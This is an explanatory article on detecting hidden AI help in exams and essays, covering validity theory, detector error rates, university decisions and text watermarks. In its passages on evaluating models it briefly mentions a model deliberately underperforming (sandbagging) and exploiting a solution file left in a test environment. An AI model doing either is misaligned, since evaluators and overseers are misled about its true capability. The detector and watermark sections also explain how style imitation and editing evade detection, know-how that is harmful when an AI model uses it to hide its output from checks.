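# Detecting undisclosed AI assistance in assessments, and what it shows about measuring capability

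## What an assessment claims about a person or a model

An assessment is a procedure for finding out what a candidate can do. An examiner sets tasks, scores the responses and treats the score as evidence of ability. Undisclosed AI assistance is help from an AI system that the candidate hides, although the rules forbid it or require the candidate to declare it. It makes the score unreliable as evidence of the candidate's own ability. The problem became widespread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, because the program could do many of the tasks that universities set. Examiners now look for hidden help by checking the finished text, records of how it was produced and patterns in the scores, by watching candidates on camera and by interviewing them afterwards. People who test AI systems have a related problem, since a model's score can also overstate or understate what the model can do.

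In March 2026, 40 of 86 take-home exams in an economics course at Brown University received a mark of 100, according to Fortune (2026). On its own, a mark of 100 shows only that the answers agree with the marking scheme. The examiner also wants to conclude that the student worked the answers out and could do the same with other questions on the syllabus. *How do we balance assessment security and flexibility in e-assessment* (2022), by the exam-software company Inspera, follows the education researcher Gordon Joughin in defining assessment as both observing what students have done and inferring from it what they are capable of.

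### From a score to an ability

In educational measurement, whether that inference holds is a question of construct validity. The "construct" is what the examiner cares about but cannot observe directly, such as a grasp of mathematical economics. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, and is not a fixed property of the test. An exam can therefore be judged valid only as evidence of something specific. A perfect take-home paper may be good evidence that a student can obtain a correct solution over a weekend, but poor evidence that the student could find one alone in a room.

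Michael Kane, a later measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure in which the assessor states the claim, lists what must be true for the score to support it, gathers evidence for and against each item, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. They write it as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. Without A, the measurement implies very little. Their conditions for a benchmark have close counterparts for an exam paper.

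| Step in the inference | What must hold for a benchmark score | What must hold for the exam paper |
|---|---|---|
| From these questions to others like them | The test items are independent of the model, sampled at random and numerous enough | The student had not seen the answers, and the questions are a fair and large enough sample of the syllabus |
| From this test to other tests | Scores hold up on related benchmarks and under other ways of scoring | The student would do about as well in another format |
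| From tests to the ability itself | Tasks, data and scoring capture what the ability consists of | The questions call for economics, and not just recall of worked examples |
| From the ability to a decision | Acting on the score serves its purpose, is fair across groups and does no wider harm | Passing the student does the same |

For an exam paper to support a claim about a person, the candidate must also have produced the answers, under the conditions the examiner had in mind. This is so obvious in an exam hall that nobody states it. Kane compared the steps in such an inference to the spans of a bridge, where a single failure can close the whole crossing. Hidden help breaks the first step, from the answers to the candidate. Even if the questions sample the syllabus perfectly and the marking is flawless, the examiner cannot then use the paper to judge what the student can do.

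An assessment can sometimes support a ranking even when its absolute scores don't transfer to new data. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the benchmark could therefore still support the weaker claim about which model was better. Hidden help can make the ranking unreliable too, because it can lift candidates who use it above those who don't.

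Some philosophers hold a rival view, that a test is valid when the ability it is meant to measure causes the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible, because the causal account describes what validity is and the other describes how to argue for it. Both lead to the same conclusion about hidden help. If a chatbot wrote the answers, the student's knowledge did not cause the mark, so the mark is not a valid measure of that knowledge.

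For AI systems, the hard step is the third one, from tests to the ability itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. Examiners can do this to a fair extent with people because they already know so much about them. Someone who can prove a theorem in welfare economics can almost certainly read a graph, so examiners don't check. Nobody has a comparable theory of how language models work, which is why Freiesleben and Zezulka advise against simply giving models tests designed for humans.

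### Unaided skill, aided skill and undisclosed assistance

An examiner may want to measure a person's unaided skill, which is what they can do without AI help under stated conditions, or their aided skill, which is what they can do with a stated set of AI tools. Both are worth measuring, and an employer may well care more about aided skill. Undisclosed assistance spoils either measurement because the examiner is mistaken about the conditions under which the person worked.

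Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that a submission is valid if it represents the student's actual capability, and that AI use becomes unacceptable when it threatens that validity. They prefer this standard to lists of forbidden acts, which go out of date and which scholars disagree about. Some scholars count reading a condensed study guide in place of the set text as cheating, and with a broad enough list a survey can find that more than 90% of students cheat. In their view, refusing credit for work that cannot show the student's capability "is simply assessment, not punishment". They also criticise examiners, arguing that a high-stakes test is a poor one if it depends on students not using AI but has no way to stop them.

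This seems to explain correctly why the mark cannot stand. It explains less about why lying to an examiner differs from misreading the instructions, a question the paper deliberately treats as secondary. In practice, an institution needs both a statement of what the mark is evidence for and a rule the student could have known about. Four cases show how much the statement matters.

A spelling checker supplies the answers in a spelling test, but using one for a history essay doesn't affect the claim about the candidate's historical reasoning. It may even improve the measurement, since Messick counts irrelevant language demands among the things that make scores understate a candidate's knowledge.

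A student writes an economics essay in Spanish and uses a machine to translate it into English. The economics is the student's own, but if the mark also stands for the ability to write academic English, the essay is no longer evidence for that part of the claim. Messick discusses a similar case, in which skill in communicating mathematics might count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". He calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Degree courses make it harder to answer when they certify subject knowledge and good English together without mentioning the English.

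**An AI outline.** The student asks a chatbot for a thesis and a sequence of points, then writes every sentence. This can undermine the assessment more than the translation does, although it looks more innocent because none of the final words in the translation are the student's. If the essay was meant to show that the student can choose a position and organise an argument for it, the chatbot did the assessed part, and the student's wording is evidence of a different ability.

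A student who submits a fully generated essay has delegated the whole task. The essay provides no evidence of the student's unaided skill, and only weak evidence of their skill with AI, since the examiner cannot tell whether the student steered the system, checked its output or read it at all.

Unless the rules forbid the help outright, disclosing it changes how the work can be marked. A marker who knows that AI wrote the outline can mark only the prose, ask the student to defend the structure, or set that part again, rather than unknowingly giving the student credit for the outline.

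### How often a flag is right

Any method for detecting undisclosed assistance will miss some assisted work and flag some honest work, so it takes two numbers to describe its accuracy. The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of assisted work that the method flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest work that it flags. For an accused student, the important number is the probability that a flagged essay was assisted. An examiner can calculate it only by combining both rates with the base rate, the share of all submitted work that was assisted.

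If 100 of 1,000 essays are assisted, a method with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the assisted essays and 9 of the 900 unassisted ones, so 91% of its 99 flags are right. If only 20 of the essays are assisted, the same method flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 unassisted ones. About 65% of its flags are then right, which means roughly one in three flagged students did nothing wrong.

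| Assisted essays in 1,000 | Assisted essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 20 | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 11 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

The share of flags that are correct is db / (db + f(1 − b)), where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate. A flag from this method multiplies the odds of assistance by d/f, which is 90. Odds of 1 to 9 before the flag therefore become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become a little under 2 to 1.

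When assistance is rare, a higher detection rate makes flags only slightly more reliable. With 20 assisted essays, a method that caught every one of them would still be right in only 67% of its flags. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% instead would raise the figure to 79%. To know how far to trust its flags, a university also needs the base rate, which it has to estimate from another source because it cannot observe undisclosed assistance directly. A low number of flags does not establish the base rate either, because the method in the example misses one assisted essay in ten and gives no indication of which ones it missed.

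The same arithmetic applies when evaluators scan an AI system's transcripts for signs of cheating on a test. Their scanners have false positives too.

### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

Hidden help raises a score above the candidate's ability, but other factors can also make a score too high or too low. Messick called these two kinds of error construct-irrelevant easiness and construct-irrelevant difficulty. His examples of easiness are a reading test whose passage some candidates already know and a sight-reading exam that happens to use a piece the musician has practised. These candidates score too high without cheating. His example of difficulty is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly hard wording, which gives poor readers a score below what they know. A noisy room or a lack of motivation has the same effect.

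An examiner cannot tell from a gap between two scores which one is wrong. The Brown Daily Herald (2026), in *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path forward*, quotes an economist who has noticed "perfect performance" on homework and "poor performance" on tests. The economist suspects AI use and may well be right, but the same scores could also come from students who know the material and do badly under time pressure, in which case the test is the faulty measurement.

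A model's score can also be too high or too low. It is too high if the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination, or if the model finds a solution file left in the test environment. It is too low if the model misunderstands the required format, refuses a task it could have done, or runs out of its allotted computation halfway through. The model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

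A success therefore shows more about a model's capability than a failure does. If the evaluator has ruled out leaks and loopholes, solving a problem shows that the model can solve it, while failing shows only that it failed under those settings. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability evaluation of its own model gives a lower bound on what the model can do, and that other people may get more out of it.

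### Capability elicitation

Evaluators close part of that gap through capability elicitation, which means getting a system to show the best performance it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, uses a slightly looser definition. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, so that they can be measured at a level relevant to the test's purpose. An evaluator testing whether a model could help an attacker needs to find its best performance, but one testing how a customer-service bot will behave on an ordinary day does not.

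The techniques are mostly ordinary. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several generated answers. It cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who skips them could greatly underestimate what a determined user might get the model to do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accordingly asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records.

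The evaluation group METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Its guidelines tell evaluators to fix spurious failures and allow them to count a run that failed this way as a success. METR wants to know what somebody could get from the model with moderate effort, and a refusal that a little further training would remove is poor evidence of inability. A university, by contrast, would not give marks for an answer a student declined to write. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide cleanly into these two kinds.

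Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability. If an evaluator keeps adjusting prompts until the score on a set of questions goes up, the evaluator has partly fitted the prompts to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the work. It recommends tuning on one part of the test, typically 70 to 80% of the items, and reporting results only from a separate part that nobody looked at during tuning.

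A model's score, like a student's, is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, and researchers often don't report them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations of language models, including "reasoning" models, which can work through a problem at length before answering and often let the user switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed which setting the researchers had used. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because reasoning was switched off.

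## Detectors that read the finished text

A marker usually has only the text of a take-home essay from which to judge how the student produced it. A text detector is a program that estimates from the text whether a language model wrote it. It gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate (the share of human-written texts flagged) and the detection rate (the share of AI-written texts flagged).

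Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. But a university has to pick a threshold to use a detector, and one that ranks texts well can still flag far too many honest students if the threshold is too low.

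### Measuring how predictable the wording is

A language model writes by giving a probability to every word that could come next and choosing one, usually a likely one. The simplest detectors run a finished text through a model and record how probable each word was, given the words before it. After "the committee reached a", the word "decision" is likely and "ferry" is not. If nearly every word in an essay was likely, the detector flags the essay as suspect.

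The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N words it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word in turn. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model had been guessing among 20 equally likely words all the way through. Predictable text has low perplexity.

Many detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within the text. People tend to follow a plain sentence with an odd one, while AI prose is often more even. GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on both measures, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, built a detector of this kind at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Most newer models don't let outsiders compute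 perplexity directly, so Hao used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compute it for all the essays. A statistical classifier then learned which combinations of whole-essay perplexity and variation in perplexity between sentences indicated AI.

Text can be predictable for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Lelong reports in the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen* that a professor ran the first pages of *Moby-Dick* through a detector, which rated them 44% AI. If that detector measures predictability, the result makes sense, because language models are trained on many copies of the novel and can easily predict its sentences. Some newer methods are meant to correct for such effects. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities from two models, so that a topic that is hard for both to predict counts for less.

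Predictability alone is now a weak signal. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports an AUROC of 0.48 for a plain likelihood measure on a set of news texts, slightly worse than chance. ImBD, which first trains its scoring model on machine-style text, reached 0.97 on the same set.

### Training a classifier on examples

The other main kind of detector learns from examples. A developer collects many texts by people and many by AI systems, labels each one, and trains a neural network to tell them apart, without specifying which features to use. The two collections should match in topic, length and genre, because a network trained only on human blog posts and AI essays can do well by learning to distinguish blog posts from essays.

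The developer can then retrain the network on its own mistakes, a technique called hard-negative mining. They run the network over a large pool of human writing, add the passages it wrongly flags to the training set with the label "human", and train again. Each round concentrates on the human writing that looks most like AI output. Pangram, a commercial detector that doesn't use perplexity, is trained this way, and its makers report that repeated rounds push the false-positive rate towards zero.

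A trained detector can still perform poorly. Hao notes that networks trained directly on raw text tend to be slightly more accurate on familiar material than classifiers built on measured features, but can get sharply worse on new questions, genres or AI models. It is also hard to explain to a student why such a network flagged an essay. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the features that most influenced classification differed markedly between datasets, which suggests that many classifiers learn patterns specific to their training data rather than a stable mark of machine authorship.

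### The failures of 2023 and second-language writers

The first detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, if one essay in ten was AI-assisted, about three in four flags would have been wrong. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested fourteen tools in 2023, and none reached 80% accuracy.

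A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford did more than any other result to turn universities against detectors. They gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English proficiency. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, a figure that CUNY Graduate Center's *Reflective Practice* also cites. The average rate of wrong flags on essays by American pupils was under 10%.

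People writing carefully in a second language use a narrower vocabulary and safer sentence patterns, so their text is more predictable and has lower perplexity. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) gives this as the reason detectors flag their writing as AI, and it is probably right about the 2023 tools.

Some detectors may not have this bias. Hao, whose employer has an interest in detection working, cites later research at ETS by Jiang and colleagues (2024). They used a much larger set of essays and found that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. Liang's sample was small, and its two groups of essays differed in topic and purpose.

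Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, held those differences constant by comparing 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. The manuscripts came from a professional editing service that employs one of the three researchers. If awkward English triggered false flags, editing should reduce them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing lowered the false-positive rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which works from word probabilities, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Good academic English is predictable too, so some detectors could become more likely to flag a student's writing after the student pays for help with grammar or gets better at English.

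### Newer detectors on clean tests

The evidence on the best commercial products has changed a great deal since 2023. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2 output. Their human sample was 1,992 passages written before 2020, taken from news, blogs, product and restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four AI models then wrote passages that matched these in content and length.

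Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of AI passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai did somewhat worse, especially on short reviews. The open-source classifier wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human text, depending on the genre, so free detectors are a poor basis for judging all detectors.

Jabarian and Imas also propose a better way to compare detectors, which they call a policy cap. The institution first decides what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, say 0.5% of honest work. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate is at or below the cap, and measures how much AI text it still catches. Of the four detectors, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

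The detectors' headline error rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned the thresholds for each genre on the same passages they used for the test. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A university can't tune thresholds this way on its own essays because it doesn't know which ones were written with AI. Pangram also performed well with externally imposed thresholds, which makes its result more convincing than those of the other detectors.

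Epoch AI's June 2026 test avoided this problem by accepting each product's own verdict at its default setting. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 published bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote passages under two conditions. In one, the prompt only named a topic. In the other, the model was given five passages by one author and had to write in the same style.

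| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Style-imitating scientific passages missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

So text that an AI system writes in its ordinary voice is now easy to catch, at least in passages of this length. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found the same in a smaller check, where Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts from three recent models. Text that imitates an author is harder to catch, and scientific prose is the hardest genre, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for a personal voice. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author.

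The zeros for human text are impressive, but the true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false flags in 495 independent passages is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁵. That chance is still 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the test cannot rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. It therefore falls just short of showing that either product meets the 0.5% cap, which would require about 600 passages with no false flags.

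The passages were not fully independent either, since each author contributed five. In the worst case, where a detector treats all of an author's passages alike, the test amounts to 99 observations and the upper limit is about 3%. The true limit is presumably between 0.6% and 3%. Across 10,000 honest essays, those rates would produce 60 and 300 false flags.

### Student work

Neither test used student essays, and the results on student work are worse. The largest study, *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026), ran 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on code and short coursework. They were also biased against science and engineering students, whose subjects require formulaic writing. When the researchers edited AI text, up to 88% of it went undetected.

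Essays that mix human and AI writing are hard for detectors to assess, even when no one has tried to hide the AI use. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports an experiment in which Lucky Atamhenwan put 81 essays through Turnitin, the plagiarism software that many universities already use. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but it struggled with those that were partly AI-written. In *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'*, Turnitin told Times Higher Education that it deliberately reports no AI score below 20% and accepts some misses to keep false positives under 1%.

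Another comparison from 2026 shows that a detector's accuracy can depend on which AI product wrote the text. Researchers had OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, produce forty complete papers. On average, Pangram estimated that 86% of the text was AI-generated, while GPTZero and Copyleaks estimated about 14%. Turnitin gave 21 of the papers a score of zero and marked the other 19 only as below 20%. Yet on forty papers that combined human and AI sections, with a true AI share of 46%, Turnitin's average estimate was 34%, so it did detect AI text in those papers. A university that had tested its detector only on ordinary chatbot text would not have expected it to miss whole papers.

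### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement between detectors comes from their thresholds. Park and colleagues tested 13 detectors on the same human manuscripts from before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates from 0.0% to 100.0%. The four simplest measures flagged nearly everything, including the versions that native speakers had edited. The main problem with such detectors is that their thresholds are wrong for academic prose. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, but this part of the study contained no AI text, so a detector that never flags anything would have done at least as well.

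The same thing happens across languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, and one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages. When the researchers reset other detectors' thresholds using Kazakh human text, the false-positive rates on new passages were between 0.6% and 1.4%, but the detectors then missed much of the AI text. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the detector with the 81.4% rate, because it tended to score human text higher than AI text.

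Researchers also test detectors on different kinds of AI writing. A prompt like "Write an article about machine learning" leaves the model free to use its own phrasing. A student is more likely to ask for a summary of a source or a better version of a paragraph. In a study of Wikipedia editing, *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) found that text from such narrow tasks resembles human writing more closely. A detector can do very well on text from open-ended prompts but badly on text from these narrower tasks.

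Researchers don't agree on what a detector should find. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that nobody has a precise definition of AI-generated text, and that human editing blurs any definition. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, make a similar complaint about what counts as harmful use. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar, researchers can disagree about whether flagging it is an error. Arab World Books quotes a 2025 experiment by Saha and Feizi in which detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of human texts that GPT-4o had only minimally polished. Epoch AI's figures also depend on such a choice, since counting Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as catches would reduce its miss rate on imitated style from 10.1% to 6.1%.

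A detector responds to whether a person or a machine chose the words, but the examiner may care about who came up with the argument, so a flag may be a poor guide to whether the mark is valid. A student who writes an economics essay in Spanish and has a machine translate it may be flagged even though the economics is their own. A student who takes an outline from a chatbot and writes every sentence themselves probably won't be.

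Another weakness of all the clean tests is that their human text predates ChatGPT. Testers choose such text because they can be sure no chatbot wrote it. But people have since read a great deal of AI prose, and Lelong quotes the AI researcher Thomas Winters, who says that typical AI phrasings have become more common in ordinary language. An honest student in 2026 may sound more like a chatbot than a blogger did in 2019. Nobody knows how much this raises the false-positive rate, because recent student writing that is certainly unaided is hard to collect except under supervision.

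### When a new model arrives

A detector can also get worse even if nobody changes it, because students move on to new models. Hao measured this with essays that seven OpenAI models wrote on two public GRE questions. He trained a separate detector on each model's essays and tested it on the essays from all the other models.

Each detector worked well on essays from the model it was trained on. Detectors trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini also worked on essays from the other four, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. But they generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5, which resembled each other and not the rest. A detector that had looked reliable could therefore fail on the same company's next model. A detector trained on essays from all seven models did well on every one, so the fix is to keep collecting new output and retraining.

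That is feasible for an organisation like ETS, which sets fixed questions and holds large numbers of human-written answers. It can also generate a couple of hundred AI essays for each question and look for submissions that overlap with them, which sometimes finds AI passages in a partly human essay. A lecturer who sets a new essay question every term has no such collection of essays and depends on the vendor to keep the detector up to date.

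### How far text alone can go

Better engineering cannot remove every limit on these detectors. Suppose we listed every possible essay on a topic, with the probability that a student would write it and the probability that an AI system would. The total variation distance (TV) between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of essays. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the student and the AI system would never produce the same essay.

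The essays that a detector flags are one such set. The detection rate d is the probability that an AI essay falls into it, and the false-positive rate f is the probability that a human one does. So the gap between them cannot be larger than TV:

d − f ≤ TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI essays is 0.3 and the university allows a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, no detector can catch more than 30.5% of AI essays. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues used TV to show that a detector's AUROC can be at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.76 in this example.

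This result doesn't establish how large TV is, so it doesn't prove that detection is hopeless, as people sometimes claim. Epoch AI's results suggest that TV is close to 1 for plainly prompted text, since two detectors separated the two groups almost perfectly. Longer texts also give a detector more evidence, while it hardly makes sense to ask who wrote a single word. Imitating a person's style brings the distributions closer together, and the ceiling on detector performance will fall as models get better at it. The passages that Pangram missed may still have been detectable in principle, because a miss can result from a weakness in the detector.

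### Human readers

Human raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* were right 19% of the time, although many teachers believe they can recognize AI-generated text. The raters judged texts that ranged from fully human to fully AI-generated. They called 12 of the 30 human texts a mixture and 13 AI. They did worse on the fully AI-generated texts, getting 3 of 30 right.

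Some people are far better at spotting AI text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with five people who regularly used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 nonfiction articles. They noticed words that AI overuses, but also weighed clarity, originality and formality, and they remained accurate when the AI text had been paraphrased. Familiarity with AI writing seems to explain much of the difference, though voting also helps because one reader's mistake rarely decides the outcome.

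A university could train markers to recognise AI-written text, but it would be impractical to have five experts read every essay. Jabarian and Imas make the same point about scale. Confidence is not a good substitute for expertise, and a marker who has never checked their guesses against known cases doesn't know their own false-positive rate.

### Why universities are switching detectors off

Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin had announced a false-positive rate of about 1%, and Vanderbilt calculated that at this rate the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted in 2022. Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detectors, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer one, as Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) records. By October 2026, the news agency AFP had reported the trend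 in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

Washington State University cancelled its AI detector contract in February 2026. The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that almost 1,500 were falsely flagged. Like Vanderbilt's, this figure is the vendor's 1% false positive rate multiplied by the number of submissions, and nobody counted actual mistakes. Even if the 1% rate is right, the estimate is a little too high, because only honest work can be falsely flagged. The university had a second reason for cancelling. According to Token Runner, its hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in one in three AI cases from 2023 to 2025 because the detector's score was the only evidence.

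Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a degree. At 0.5%, a student who submits 30 honest assignments has a 14% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a student whose style sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again. Most students would then have a smaller risk, and a few would have a much larger one.

The few students who are wrongly flagged have trouble defending themselves, because an AI score, unlike a plagiarism report, doesn't identify a source they can check. At Adelphi University in New York, Turnitin rated student Orion Newby's essay 100% AI, while other detectors rated it 0%. Newby took the university to court and won, because the university had not followed its own disciplinary procedure or allowed a fair appeal. In England and Wales, the student ombudsman published four cases of alleged AI misconduct in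 July 2025. According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*, three involved international or second-language students, and three ended wholly or partly in the student's favour.

Mashabane (2026) found in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that some South African universities had stopped using detectors and that many would not accept a score as conclusive evidence. KU Leuven in Belgium uses Turnitin to check for plagiarism but not for AI use. A committee at Boise State University concluded in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) that detectors did not add enough value to justify adopting them, and it opposed using their output as evidence of misconduct.

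Hao thinks bans are an overreaction and compares them to banning cars because of accidents. This is partly right, since some of the decisions rest on the tools of 2023 and the best detectors are now much better. Meanwhile, the share of British undergraduates who put AI text straight into their assignments rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026, according to the survey that Do cites. But no vendor can yet point to a large independent test on recent writing by honest students, the people a university could wrongly accuse. Until one can, a flag from a good detector is a reason to look at the student's drafts or ask them about the essay, but is not enough on its own to justify punishment.

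## Watermarks and trap questions

Text detectors rely on wording alone, but companies and examiners can take steps in advance to make AI text recognisable. The company that runs a model can watermark its output with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a matching test can find. An examiner can include trap questions, which lead an AI system to a distinctive wrong answer.

### Counting green words

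Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a watermark that acts just before the model chooses each token. A program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the green tokens more likely. The split changes with the previous token, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a".

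Banning red tokens outright would damage the text, because it would sometimes forbid a word the model almost always writes, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The softer version adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before the model turns its scores into probabilities, which multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. Suppose the model is choosing between one green word and one red word. If they are equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%, but if the red word starts at 99%, its probability falls only to 93%. The watermark therefore has most of its effect where the model has several plausible words to choose from.

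To test an essay, someone with the key recreates each split and counts the green tokens. They don't need access to the model. If the two lists are the same size, a writer who doesn't know the key will pick a green token about half the time. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the test computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance predicts. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green, where chance predicts 100. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 tries.

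Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with passages of about 200 tokens. They set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. With δ = 2, the test detected 98.4% of roughly 500 marked passages and flagged no human-written ones. Detection fell to 77% with δ = 1.

Watermarks appeal to universities mainly because of their low false-positive rate. An ordinary detector may wrongly flag students who write plainly or formulaically, but plain prose is no more likely than any other to match a watermark's secret key. At a threshold of z = 4, 10,000 honest essays should produce about 0.3 false flags, compared with 100 for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate.

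Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an honest essay about him gains a green token every time it uses his full name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fix this by counting each repeated pair only once. An essay that openly quotes a chatbot at length could also be flagged, and no adjustment to the counting would prevent that.

### Tournament sampling

The green-list method changes how often the model uses each word, which can make the writing worse. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid this, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The program draws several candidates for the next token from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them. A three-round tournament has eight candidates. In the first round, a function that depends on a secret key and the last four tokens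 gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher number wins, and a random choice settles ties. Each later round uses a different function, until one token is left. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

The test recomputes these numbers for each token in the text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In a first-round match between two different tokens, both have a 0 a quarter of the time. Otherwise the winner has a 1, so the winner's number averages 0.75. If the model is so certain of the next token that it draws the same one twice, the match has no effect and the average stays at 0.5.

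A match between two candidate tokens favours neither when averaged over all possible keys, so each token is chosen as often as it would be without the watermark.

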